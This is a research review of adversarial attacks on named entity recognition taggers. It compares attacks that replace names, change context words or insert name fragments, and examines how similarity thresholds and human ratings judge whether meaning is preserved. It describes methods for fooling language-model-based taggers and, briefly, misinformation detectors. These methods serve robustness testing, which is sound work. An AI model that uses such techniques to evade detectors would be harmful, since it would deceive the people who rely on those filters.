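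Other experiments point to the low end of that range. Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, shuffled the names of each type across the CoNLL-2003 test set, so that each name got one random replacement. F1 fell by three or four points for the three taggers they tested. In Walkowiak's Polish data, replacing the names raised the share of names missed by a RoBERTa-based tagger from 5% to about 9%. If each replacement had a 4% chance of causing a failure, an attacker with 50 independent tries would succeed 87% of the time. This is only a rough check because the taggers and datasets differ, but it suggests that most of the 97.5% comes from the number of tries.

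The success rate still means that nearly every sentence has some replacement name that the tagger gets wrong. On every dataset except CoNLL-2003, the names that caused errors were significantly rarer in the training data than the names they replaced. Capitalization may partly explain the exception, since the CoNLL-2003 taggers failed when "NEW YORK" replaced "New York".

A real attacker probably couldn't use this method. Someone who wants an anonymization system to leak a person's name can't swap that name for another, and a phisher has to keep the name of the company they are imitating. The entity attack is better understood as a test of how well a tagger handles unseen names, and for that purpose the tagger's failure rate after a single random replacement is the more useful figure.

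### RockNER and other tests without a search

*RockNER* comes closer to measuring that rate, because it gives each name one random replacement. It links the name to its entry in Wikidata, an open database of facts, to find its class, such as "big city" for Beijing. It then draws another name from the same class, so "I thank my Beijing friends" becomes "I thank my Bari friends". It replaces names of people with random combinations of real first, middle and last names.

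The replacements are only partly random, though. The developers showed each candidate name to the taggers without a sentence and kept only the names that the taggers got wrong. They also changed context words, choosing from several altered versions of a sentence one that lowered the score of an older tagger, a recurrent network with a CRF layer. The table gives F1 on OntoNotes.

| Tagger | Original | Names replaced | Context changed | Both |
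|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT with CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa with CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

The BERT tagger lost 31 points when the names were replaced, far more than the three or four points lost in the shuffling experiment. The shuffled names come from the same news stories, and many of them also occur in the training data. In the altered OntoNotes test set, only 17% of the words in geopolitical names had occurred in the training data, compared with 76% in the original. The filter must also account for some of the loss, but there is no result without it, so we can't tell how much.

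*RockNER* concludes that taggers memorize names instead of reasoning from context. The filter makes this a reasonable test, because a tagger that can't recognize "Bari" alone has to use the rest of the sentence. The BERT tagger still reached an F1 of 59.2, so it got a good deal of information from context. A sentence can also leave the entity type open. "I thank my Bari friends" would make sense if Bari were a city, a company or a football club.

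Its evidence that name changes and context changes expose different flaws is weaker. The two changes caused errors on almost entirely different names, with a Jaccard index (the number of names in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.04. But two unrelated sets of errors would also overlap by about 0.04 if name changes caused new errors on about 29% of names and context changes on about 5%, which are the falls in F1 for the RoBERTa tagger.

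With both changes, the RoBERTa tagger's type errors increased more than its missed names. The share of names it found with the right boundary but the wrong type rose from 4.5% to 14.3%, while the share it missed completely rose from 7.1% to 10.8%. The taggers often confused mountains and rivers with cities and countries.

Srinivasan and Vajjala found the same tendency on CoNLL-2003. When they shuffled names and also changed up to three context words, F1 fell by nine points under strict matching but by only three when entity type was ignored. In one of their examples, "Hyderabad" replaced "Syria" in "the second costly blunder by Syria in four minutes", and the tagger labelled it an organization. When "hours" also replaced "minutes", the tagger labelled "Hyderabad" a location. Most of these errors wouldn't affect an anonymization system that removes every type of name.

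Taggers can also give too much weight to a familiar name. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (2021) gives the example of "Gonzales", which taggers labelled a person in a sentence that clearly described a city. Newer models still have this bias. *Padārtha* (2026), a benchmark for classical Sanskrit, tested 1,227 mentions in which a name had a less common meaning. Fine-tuned models mislabelled 27% to 33% of them, at least as many as they labelled correctly. They also had far higher recall on names from the training data than on new ones. Google's Gemini, a large language model, did better on new names, with a recall of 56% to 67%.

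*Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) concludes that large language models do not rely mainly on memorization, which seems to contradict this. But it replaced the names of the labels with arbitrary symbols and left the text unchanged. This tests whether a model has memorized links between entities and labels such as "person". A model could pass this test and still be much better at recognizing familiar names than new ones.

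A tagger can fail on realistic text for reasons other than unfamiliar names. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested software that finds personal data, including spaCy's large English model, which is not built on BERT. The spaCy model's recall for locations fell from 72.5% in tidy sentences to 45.7% in run-on, misspelled or abbreviated ones. They attribute this drop to invented city names such as "Kellieborough", which were not in the model's training data. But they used the same program to generate the names in both sets, so novelty alone can't explain the difference. The missing punctuation and sentence structure probably matter more.

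### Substitutes proposed by a language model

A synonym list ignores the sentence around a word. BERT-Attack and CLARE, both originally attacks on classifiers, instead use a language model to propose words that fit the context. BERT-Attack uses BERT and only replaces words. CLARE masks a position and fills it with DistilRoBERTa, a smaller relative of RoBERTa, so it can replace a word, insert one, or merge two into one. Both attacks test the proposals on the victim model and keep those that harm its predictions most.

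The words a language model proposes usually fit the grammar, but they can change the meaning. In "The company bought flowers", it might well propose "sold" for "bought". BERT-Attack and CLARE therefore also compare the sentence vectors of the original and the changed text. Simoncini and Spanakis adapted both attacks for taggers. Their version of BERT-Attack required a similarity of only 0.4 and could change up to 40% of the words in a sentence. Their version of CLARE left out merging.

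Attacks on classifiers don't need to preserve names. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) found that all the attacks it compared replaced proper nouns and abbreviations. One changed "Congress" to "Senate", which hardly matters when classifying news stories by topic. In a test of a tagger, the same swap would turn a context attack into an entity attack, so anyone who adapts a newer classifier attack to NER needs to stop it from changing names.

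Chen and colleagues replaced five context words per sentence, either with random WordNet synonyms or with words that RoBERTa predicted for the masked positions. RoBERTa's words lowered F1 much more, while making the sentences only slightly less similar to the originals. Part of the extra drop could be due to label shift, because RoBERTa can replace "rackets" with a word that makes "Wilson" a person.

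Replacements from a language model can cause many tagging errors even when they aren't selected to mislead the tagger. Srinivasan and Vajjala masked up to three random words outside the names and accepted the model's suggestions without testing them on the tagger.

| F1 on English CoNLL-2003 | Transformer tagger | Stanza | Flair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91 | 92 | 92 |
| Names shuffled | 87 | 89 | 89 |
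| People and places replaced with generated names | 84 | 85 | 86 |
| Up to three context words replaced | 84 | 85 | 85 |
| Names shuffled and context words replaced | 82 | 85 | 83 |

Here, changing the context did more harm than shuffling the names, the reverse of the pattern on OntoNotes. One reason may be that the method could mask any word outside a name, including function words and punctuation, whereas *RockNER* changed only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. One altered sentence begins "We suspect the these killings" and ends with a comma instead of a full stop. The method also did not rule out replacements that were names.

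Researchers have found conflicting results on how well context attacks work on noisy text. Chen and colleagues found that theirs did less damage on W-NUT than on the two more formal datasets. They explain that taggers trained on short, misspelled posts can't rely much on context. But Dirkson and colleagues' context attack succeeded more often on W-NUT than on CoNLL-2003.

Different measures may explain the disagreement. Dirkson and colleagues attacked only names that the tagger had originally found, while Chen and colleagues measured the fall in F1, which is smaller when F1 starts low. An attack that removes 10% of a tagger's F1 lowers it by nine points from 90 but by only six from 60, which is about the level that Srinivasan and Vajjala's tagger reached on W-NUT. F1 can even rise, because a change sometimes helps the tagger find a name it had missed. In their test, shuffling the names raised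 F1 on W-NUT from 60 to 63. A small fall in F1 is therefore poor evidence that noisy text protects a tagger.

### Inserting part of a name

ViBA, the attack by Yang and colleagues, inserts the first or last word of a name elsewhere in the sentence. They had noticed that taggers depend heavily on these boundary words. When they masked them in the English part of OntoNotes, the probability of the correct type fell by nearly 50%, much more than when they masked the words in between.

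ViBA tries both boundary words of every name at every permitted position. It counts a success in either of two situations:

- The tags of other words change. In one sentence, the tagger recognized "Paul Fischer" as a person but no longer did so after the attack inserted "Fischer" at the beginning.
- The tag of the inserted word depends on the original name. The tagger labelled an inserted "South" a geopolitical entity, but stopped doing so when the attack masked "South Korea" elsewhere in the sentence.

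The table shows the results for BERT-base. MSRA is a dataset of Chinese news.

| Dataset | Sentences with a success | Names for which other tags changed | Names on which the inserted word's tag depended |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-NUT 2017 | 57.1% | 54.9% | 75.7% |
| OntoNotes, English | 73.2% | 22.3% | 55.4% |
| MSRA | 91.2% | 42.6% | 75.8% |
| OntoNotes, Chinese | 85.5% | 55.4% | 61.8% |

The second kind of success is not clearly an error. A reader who sees a stray "Fischer" in a sentence about Paul Fischer will assume that it refers to him, and may be less sure if the full name is hidden. It is sensible for a tagger to use one mention of a name to interpret another. On English OntoNotes, only 22.3% of names produced the first kind of success. Even that figure is based on comparing the new tags with the tagger's earlier output, so correcting an old mistake would also count as a success.

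The number of tries matters here too. The Chinese sentences average about 46 tokens and the English ones 20 to 24, so ViBA has roughly twice as many places to insert a word in Chinese. Yang and colleagues mention the smaller search space as a reason for the lower English rates.

They also compared ViBA with two other attacks on a RoBERTa-large tagger. On English OntoNotes, ViBA succeeded on 70.0% of sentences, CLARE on 55.0% and *RockNER* on 17.1%. The other attacks counted as successful only if they changed the predicted tags, whereas ViBA could also succeed by its second criterion. The 17.1% is also hard to reconcile with *RockNER*'s own results, in which replacing the names lowered every tagger's F1 by at least 29 points on the same dataset. ViBA is clearly faster, though, processing sentences more than 90 times as fast as CLARE.

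### SeqAttack's comparison

Simoncini and Spanakis ran several attacks on the same BERT tagger and 256 sentences from CoNLL-2003, with the same limits on queries and time, so their comparison is more informative than one across separate papers. Besides BERT-Attack and CLARE, they tested DeepWordBug, which edits characters, and SCPN, which paraphrases whole sentences. One version of DeepWordBug could change names, and two others could change only the context. They counted an attack as successful if the tagger mislabelled at least one name in the sentence.

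| Attack | Success | Tokens modified | Names mislabelled in successful sentences | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 98% | 99% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 edits, names allowed | 78% | 24% | 64% | 48% | 49% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 edits, context only | 27% | 18% | 24% | 86% | 92% |
| DeepWordBug, up to 30 edits, context only | 30% | 21% | 23% | 82% | 93% |
| BERT-Attack, context only | 44% | 22% | 20% | 72% | 88% |
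| CLARE, context only | 37% | 70% | 56% | 78% | 81% |
| SCPN | 18% | 66% | 58% | 90% | 92% |

Success rates in the table depend most on whether the attack may change the names. Protecting the names cut DeepWordBug's success rate from 78% to 27%, and allowing six times as many edits to the context raised it only to 30%. A success rate for character edits means little unless the report says whether the attack could change names.

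Among the attacks that did not change the names, replacing words worked better than misspelling them. It is less certain whether BERT-Attack or CLARE worked better, because their rates differ by seven points and each has a margin of error of about six points with 256 sentences. CLARE is also slow, so the limit of 120 seconds per sentence may have hurt it more than BERT-Attack.

The attack's settings can change the result a lot. In a separate experiment, Simoncini and Spanakis used BERT-Attack on a tagger trained on a third of the data, and the attack succeeded on 20% of sentences. Less training is unlikely to have made the tagger twice as robust, but the attack also had 60 seconds per sentence instead of 120 and used the looser goal function, which counts a flip between B and I as progress. The shorter time limit could have lowered the rate by ending searches early, and the looser goal could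 have lowered it by rewarding changes that don't make the tagger miss a name.

### Why BERT-Attack lowers precision so much

BERT-Attack lowered recall by 11 points and precision by 26. Precision fell more because the tagger returned many false positives. These could be ordinary words that the tagger mistook for names, or real names that the attack's filter on replacements failed to block, which would be label shift.

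The character edits favour the first explanation. DeepWordBug can misspell the context but rarely turns an ordinary word into a real name, yet precision was six points below recall with up to five edits and 11 points below with up to 30. Altered context words can evidently make this tagger mark ordinary words as names even when the correct labels have not changed.

The share of mislabelled names in the table is further evidence of this. If every successfully attacked sentence has at least one mislabelled name, an average of 20% mislabelled requires these sentences to typically have five or more names. The CoNLL-2003 test set averages about 1.5 per sentence. Sports results, which can list a dozen names, may account for the difference. Or the program may have counted some sentences as successes when the only error was labelling a non-name as a name. The three attacks with the lowest shares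 of mislabelled names also have the three widest gaps between precision and recall, as one would expect if the program counted this way.

CLARE used the same filter and modified 70% of tokens, but its precision was only three points below recall. If names often slipped through the filter, CLARE's precision should have fallen at least as far below recall as BERT-Attack's. The same objection applies to the idea that changing more words produces more invented names. The two attacks use different language models, which may propose different kinds of words.

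Changing the context does not always make a tagger mark more false names than it misses real ones. After Srinivasan and Vajjala shuffled names and replaced context words, their tagger missed more names than it falsely marked. When Zafar and Nowaczyk tested spaCy on messy text, precision stayed at 68% while recall fell from 85% to 71%. BERT-Attack's large gap between precision and recall almost disappeared on the tagger with less training, where precision was 88% and recall 89%. The gap may therefore depend on the particular tagger and settings.

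Invented names seem the likelier explanation for most of the lost precision, but only reading the altered sentences would confirm it. If the 256 sentences contain about as many names per sentence as the rest of the test set, roughly 130 of the names the tagger returned were scored as false. A person could check in an afternoon how many of those are real names.

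## Limiting the change in meaning

An attack may try hundreds of altered sentences before selecting one, too many for anyone to read, so attacks rely on automatic constraints. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) groups these constraints by what they protect and illustrates them with altered versions of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

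| What the constraint protects | A change that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Meaning | "winter's day" for "summer's day" |
| Grammar | "Shall I compares thee" |
| Spelling close to the original | "5umm3r's day" |
| An unaltered appearance | "Am I gonna compare thee" |

Not every attacker needs all four. A phishing email has to keep its message and look normal, but people who download a pirated document may not care that someone altered it, as long as the meaning is intact.

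When testing a tagger, preserving the correct labels matters most, and preserving the meaning is only an indirect way to do that. Replacing "bought" with "sold" in "The Republic of China bought flowers" reverses the meaning but leaves every label correct. Replacing "American" with "U.S." in "the American president" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label from miscellaneous to location under the CoNLL-2003 rules.

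### Cosine and angular similarity

The most common constraints on meaning compare vectors. A sentence encoder such as the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Google developed, turns a sentence into a vector of 512 numbers. The attack encodes the original and the altered sentence and calculates the cosine of the angle $\theta$ between their vectors:

$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

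The vectors $u = (3, 4)$ and $v = (4, 3)$ have a dot product of $3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3 = 24$ and each has length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. If $v$ were $(6, 8)$, which points in the same direction as $u$ but is twice as long, the similarity would be 1.

Some programs use angular similarity instead. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018), the paper that introduced USE, defines it as

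$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

with $\theta$ in radians. A cosine of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 0.451 radians and an angular similarity of about 0.86. USE's developers found that angular distance matched human similarity ratings better than cosine did. *Are Classes Clusters?* (2021) also quotes them as saying that angular distance obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the angle between two sentences is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third.

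### Constraints on words

The word vectors in the context attack by Dirkson and colleagues come from counter-fitting, a method that separates synonyms from opposites. The researchers thought that their cutoff, a cosine similarity of 0.5, was stricter than in earlier work, which they describe as using 0. But according to TextAttack, the released code of TextFooler, the attack that they adapted, already used 0.5, although its paper gives 0.7. Some attacks limit the Euclidean distance between word vectors instead. For vectors of length 1 this is the same rule in another form, as Morris and colleagues show:

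$$\lVert u - v \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$$

A minimum cosine of 0.5 therefore corresponds to a maximum distance of 1, and a minimum cosine of 0.9 corresponds to a maximum distance of about 0.45.

Counter-fitting leaves some bad substitutes. The vectors that Dirkson and colleagues used include some foreign words, so "number" could become "nombre". In "to vie for top UN post", the attack replaced "vie" with "existence", because *vie* is French for "life".

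A part-of-speech filter should catch that last change, since "vie" is a verb here and "existence" is a noun, but such filters rely on a tagger that often mislabels words with several uses. This filter also let "implication" replace "influence" and allowed errors in number, such as "one dossiers". TextAttack's version of TextFooler is even looser and deliberately allows swaps between nouns and verbs.

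Other constraints limit only how much the text changes. Examples are DeepWordBug's maximum edit distance and the 40% limit on changed words in SeqAttack's BERT-Attack. These limits are easy to calculate but don't measure meaning, and changing even one word can change a label.

### Comparing sentence thresholds

A similarity threshold is the lowest score at which the attack accepts an altered sentence. Published thresholds are hard to compare because they use different scales and sometimes contain mistakes. The table converts several of them, all of which apply to USE.

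| Attack | Threshold as written | Largest angle allowed | Cosine | Angular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE, in TextAttack | 0.936 | 21° | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| TextFooler, original code | 0.5 | 29° | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| TextBugger | 0.8 | 37° | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| BERT-Attack, in SeqAttack | 0.4 | 66° (if cosine) | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| BERT-Attack, in TextAttack | 0.2 | 78° | 0.20 | 0.56 |

TextFooler's threshold is stricter than TextBugger's, although it looks looser. According to TextAttack, TextFooler's code does not divide the angle by $\pi$, so a score of 0.5 means an angle of half a radian (about 29°). BAE, another attack on classifiers, inherited the same code. TextAttack corrects for the missing $\pi$ and obtains an angular threshold of 0.936 for BAE, but applies it as a cosine threshold, which allows angles of up to 21° instead of 11°.

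Dirkson and colleagues took their threshold of 0.8 from TextBugger. They do not say which scale they used, but this matters little because the two scales almost coincide at 0.8. TextBugger's developers, whom TextAttack quotes, chose 0.8 as a good trade-off between the quality of the altered text and its strength as an attack. A threshold chosen this way depends partly on how often the attack succeeds, which is a poor basis for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing.

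The choice between angular and cosine similarity matters much more for the threshold of 0.4 in SeqAttack's version of BERT-Attack, and Simoncini and Spanakis do not say which they used there either. An angular threshold of 0.4 would allow an angle of 108°, more than a right angle, and would reject almost nothing. Cosine is more likely, because SeqAttack builds on TextAttack, whose own version of BERT-Attack uses cosine.

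Even as a cosine similarity, 0.4 is a loose limit, but the sentences that fooled the tagger had an average similarity of 84%, so a typical one would also have passed Dirkson and colleagues' threshold of 0.8. The lower limit affects the least similar sentences, which the average doesn't show.

BERT-Attack's original developers varied the USE score threshold by dataset. In remarks quoted in TextAttack, they give 0.4 to 0.7 for IMDB, which contains long film reviews, and 0 to 0.2 for MNLI, which contains sentence pairs. They add that a USE score is "not a golden metric".

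Similarity thresholds for different encoders are not comparable. Walkowiak set a minimum cosine similarity using Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to encode whole sentences. He does not report the value, but even if he had, a reader could not convert it into a USE score.

The similarity check also depends on which sentence the altered one is compared with. Dirkson and colleagues compare each altered sentence with the original. TextAttack's version of TextFooler compares it with the previous altered version, so small changes can add up. Three changes of up to about 29° each could turn the sentence vector by as much as about 86°, which leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.07. TextAttack's version also compares windows of 15 words and skips the check for shorter texts. With these settings, an attack on a tagger would skip the check for the 12-word Sylvain sentence.

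### Why one change barely moves the score

*Are Classes Clusters?* describes two versions of USE. One averages the vectors of single words and word pairs and passes the result through a small network. The other, a transformer, updates each word's vector with information from the rest of the sentence and then averages the updated vectors. In both, each word contributes only a small share of a long sentence's vector.

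A simplified model shows the size of the effect. Suppose that a sentence vector is the plain average of $n$ word vectors, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Replacing one word with an unrelated word leaves $n - 1$ vectors in common, so

$$\cos\theta = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

In this model, where word vectors are at right angles to each other, replacing $k$ of a sentence's $n$ words gives a similarity of $1 - k/n$. Replacing one word gives 0.80 for a sentence of five words, 0.90 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. A threshold of 0.8 therefore lets an attack replace one word in five with any word at all. Real word vectors are seldom at right angles, and an ordinary substitute is somewhat similar to the original, so the score usually falls by even less.

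Inserting an unrelated word into a sentence of $n$ words gives a similarity of $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$, which is 0.95 for ten words. This lowers the score about half as much as replacing a word does, which may help explain how CLARE, which can insert words, modified 70% of tokens and still had an average similarity of 86%.

The simplified model also explains why BERT-Attack could set a higher similarity threshold for long reviews, where each changed word lowers the similarity less. TextFooler avoids this effect of length by comparing only a window of words around each change. In the simplified model, one unrelated word in a window of 15 lowers the similarity to 0.93, however long the text is.

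### What the score does not measure

A similarity score can be a poor indicator of whether the meaning has changed. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) compares "This movie is so good" with two altered versions. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) gave a similarity of 0.89 when "tasty" replaced "good", and 0.90 when "bad" replaced it.

They attribute this to how such encoders are trained. USE learns largely by predicting a sentence from the text around it, so it has the same trouble with opposites as ordinary word vectors. It was also trained on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs that people labelled by whether one sentence follows from or contradicts the other. That should have taught it something about opposites, but evidently not enough for this example.

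Similarity scores are also misleading for attacks on taggers. In Dirkson and colleagues' experiment on CoNLL-2003, the median similarity was 0.959 after replacing a name and 0.928 after replacing context words with synonyms. Name replacement scored higher even though it changes who did something or where it happened, while a good synonym preserves the meaning. It also scored higher on the other three datasets, although on W-NUT the difference was only 0.002.

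The design of the attacks may explain part of the gap. When several altered sentences caused tagging errors, both attacks kept the one most similar to the original. The entity attack succeeded far more often, so it probably had more sentences to choose from. The number of changed words probably matters less, because one synonym was enough in over 75% of successful context attacks on this dataset.

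In Simoncini and Spanakis's results, the average USE similarity was 77% for DeepWordBug, which introduces typos, and 84% to 86% for the two attacks that substitute or insert words. These averages seem to show that USE penalizes typos, even though a reader can often recover the intended word. The full results suggest a narrower explanation for the gap.

| Attack | Tokens modified | Similarity | Added grammar errors per sentence |
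|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 edits, names allowed | 24% | 77% | 1.40 |
| DeepWordBug, up to 5 edits, context only | 18% | 86% | 1.60 |
| DeepWordBug, up to 30 edits, context only | 21% | 83% | 3.05 |
| BERT-Attack | 22% | 84% | 0.26 |
| CLARE | 70% | 86% | 0.33 |
| SCPN | 66% | 59% | 0.92 |

When DeepWordBug could misspell only the context, its sentences scored as high as CLARE's. They scored low when it could also misspell names. USE may represent a misspelled name badly because it has little other information about the name, whereas a misspelled common word adds little to the sentence vector. The modification rate is also higher when DeepWordBug can misspell names, so the position of the typos may not explain the whole difference.

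A sentence-similarity threshold of 0.8 would therefore tend to reject "Bosotn" for "Boston", which most readers can correct, and accept "Denver", which is a different city. This makes sentence similarity close to useless as a safeguard against changes in meaning when an attack alters names.

Even when people rate an altered text as similar to the original, its correct label may have changed. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022) asked volunteers to rate how similar successful adversarial examples were to the original texts, using 200 examples each from AG News and MNLI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.86 for AG News and 0.89 for MNLI. When the volunteers labelled the altered texts, their labels matched the original labels in only 77% of cases for AG News and 84% for MNLI.

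Some of those mismatches would occur on unaltered text. In the test of the character attack CWBA, people scored about 90 on original AG News items. But the remaining gap is large enough that the labels need checking even when the similarity rating is high.

### Human ratings of grammar and meaning

Dirkson and colleagues had people check grammar but not meaning or labels. Four PhD students with a background in linguistics, two for each dataset, rated sentences from 1 to 5. They saw 100 original sentences and 100 from each attack. The altered sentences were made from other originals, so that the students could not compare a sentence with its altered version.

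| Rater and dataset | Average grammar rating, unaltered sentences | Context attack | Entity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, CoNLL-2003 | 3.51 | 3.05 | 3.30 |
| Rater 2, CoNLL-2003 | 4.34 | 3.68 | 4.37 |
| Rater 3, BC5CDR | 4.43 | 3.86 | 3.85 |
| Rater 4, BC5CDR | 4.78 | 4.35 | 4.67 |

All four raters gave lower scores after the context attack, and each drop was statistically significant. Dirkson and colleagues report no significant drop after the entity attack. That is odd for rater 3, whose average fell by the same amount after both attacks.

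The raters did not agree well. The weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.353 on CoNLL-2003 and 0.177 on BC5CDR. The gap between the two CoNLL-2003 raters' scores for the original sentences was larger than the drop in either rater's score after an attack. All four raters gave lower scores after an attack, so the direction of the effect is believable, but the scores are too unreliable to show how ungrammatical the sentences were.

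Morris and colleagues showed people original texts beside their altered versions, with the differences highlighted, and asked whether the changes preserved the meaning. Ten people rated each pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed a minimum average of 4. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack on classifiers, averaged 2.70.

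Ratings of similarity depend on how the question is worded. *Is BERT Really Robust?*, which introduced TextFooler, asked people whether the altered text was similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original. Scored as 1, 0.5 and 0, their answers averaged 0.91 for short film reviews. Morris and colleagues obtained an average rating of 3.37 out of 5 for TextFooler on the same dataset, which is 0.59 when their 1-to-5 scale is converted to a 0-to-1 scale. The attacked models also differed, but Morris and colleagues argue that people call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

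#### Stricter thresholds and the fall in success

They then looked for thresholds that matched people's judgement. For single words, they asked whether replacing one word with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and chose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9. For whole texts, they generated examples at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and collected ten ratings for each of 100 examples per threshold. At 0.98, people agreed on average that the meaning was the same. The 0.98 threshold applies to a BERT encoder fine-tuned to measure similarity, so it should not be copied to USE.

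Adding both thresholds and a grammar checker to TextFooler sharply reduced its success rate against BERT classifiers. The last two columns of the table show the success rate when one of the stricter constraints is removed.

| Dataset | Meaning rating, before and after | Success before | Success after | Without sentence threshold | Without word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
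| Yelp | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | – | 94.5% | 7.2% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | – | 95.1% | 14.8% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

The word threshold had the largest effect. On IMDB, removing it brought the success rate back to its old level even though the sentence threshold of 0.98 still applied, which fits the point about long texts. Removing the grammar checker raised the success rate by less than two points on every dataset, but the checker did catch real faults, since half of TextFooler's original examples contained more grammatical errors than the texts they came from.

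Morris and colleagues conclude that models are fairly robust to synonym attacks that actually preserve meaning and grammar. This conclusion may be too strong, because a very strict threshold also discards good examples. Herel and colleagues kept the loose constraints and then had five people judge a sample of 100 successful examples per dataset. Their "real" success rate counts only examples whose meaning people considered similar to the original.

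| TextFooler with USE | Success | Judged similar | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.4% | 27% | 20.4% |
| Hate-speech tweets | 69.1% | 39% | 27.0% |
| Short film reviews | 96.4% | 43% | 41.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 90.5% | 8% | 7.2% |

On short film reviews, Herel and colleagues' 41.5% success rate is about four times the rate that Morris and colleagues found with strict thresholds. Herel and colleagues attacked RoBERTa instead of BERT, and they asked raters about "similar meaning", a wording that tends to raise ratings. The true rate may lie in between. On Yelp, by contrast, both approaches left a success rate of only 5% to 7%.

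Herel and colleagues say that up to 70% of adversarial examples should be discarded. Their own results on Yelp imply 92%.

Their remedy is an encoder that averages sentence vectors from seven small classifiers, each trained on human labels. It gives the "good" and "bad" sentences a similarity of 0.63 and the "good" and "tasty" sentences 0.95. Using it in TextFooler raised the real success rate on all four datasets, with the largest gain on Yelp, from 7.2% to 36.7%. But one of the seven classifiers was trained on Yelp reviews, and others on sentiment and emotion, so the encoder was well suited to these tests. Training on sentiment doesn't teach a classifier to separate "rackets" from "guidance", the change that can turn Wilson from a company into a person. A version for taggers would need classifiers trained on labels that depend on entity types.

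### Language models as judges

More recent work adds checks or asks a large language model to compare the texts. *CAMOUFLAGE* (2025), which rewrites false claims to get past misinformation detectors, requires each rewrite to pass separate thresholds on two scores. The first is the cosine similarity of sentence vectors from the MPNet model. The second, BERTScore, matches the individual tokens of the two texts, so a changed word is less likely to be averaged out. Both scores still measure how close vectors are, and Herel and colleagues found BERTScore no better than USE at filtering out bad examples on most of their datasets.

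*From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses a language model to rate the similarity of the original and altered sentences from 1 to 10. Raising the minimum score keeps the altered sentence closer to the original but makes a successful attack harder to find. This kind of score still measures similarity and still needs a threshold.

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses more precise criteria. Its judge decides whether each of two queries entails the other, whether the new one adds irrelevant information or omits something important, and whether both have the same correct answer. The last criterion is the most useful for NER. A tester could ask the judge to mark the names and their types in the altered sentence, then compare its answer with the original labels.

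A language model can avoid some obvious mistakes of a cosine score when judging whether two texts mean the same thing. *RFCLLM* (2026), a study of how well language models understand network protocols, used both methods to compare answers with a reference. With a cosine threshold of 0.6, "Connected" and "Disconnected" counted as equivalent, while "Request token from AS" and a longer paraphrase of it did not. The language model judged both pairs correctly. However, these texts were not adversarial, and the cosine threshold was low.

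Language models also make mistakes as judges. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) gives an example where a tiny change to a text raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. This is a particular concern in an attack because the search may find sentences that both the judge and the tagger get wrong.

A tester should therefore compare the judge's ratings with human ratings before relying on it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), which trains safety filters to respond consistently to paraphrases, did this by running a small Qwen model on 1,379 sentence pairs from STS-B, a benchmark in which three people rated the similarity of each pair, and examining its precision and recall at several thresholds. The method is sound, but ordinary sentence pairs are easier to judge than adversarial ones, which is why Herel and colleagues left such benchmarks out of their evaluation.

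### A procedure for testing a tagger

The tester should start by matching the constraints to the type of edit, since no single score suits them all.

| Edit | Automatic constraints | What people should check |
|---|---|---|
| Typo in a name | edit distance relative to length; no dictionary words or other known names | whether the type of the name is still clear |
| Synonym in the context | word similarity, part of speech, similarity within a short window | whether the new word suggests another entity type |
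| Inserted word | grammar, limit on insertions, no new names | whether the word belongs to a name |
| Replaced name | same fine class, such as city or river | whether the sentence still fits that class |
| Paraphrased sentence | entailment in both directions | all labels, since the names may have moved |

The next step is to calibrate any threshold on labelled pairs from the attack itself, because a search tends to find the sentences on which an automatic check fails. For example, people might examine 200 candidate sentences and find that 130 have kept their correct labels.

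| Threshold | Accepted | Labels unchanged | Share of accepted | Good candidates lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 160 | 120 | 75% | 10 |
| 0.80 | 120 | 102 | 85% | 28 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 57 | 95% | 73 |

A threshold of 0.90 removes more of the invalid examples but also discards more than half of the valid ones, so a low success rate at that threshold would be weak evidence that the tagger is robust. If the share of examples with unchanged labels barely rises as the threshold increases, the score is a poor measure of whether edits preserve the labels, and the tester should use a different one.

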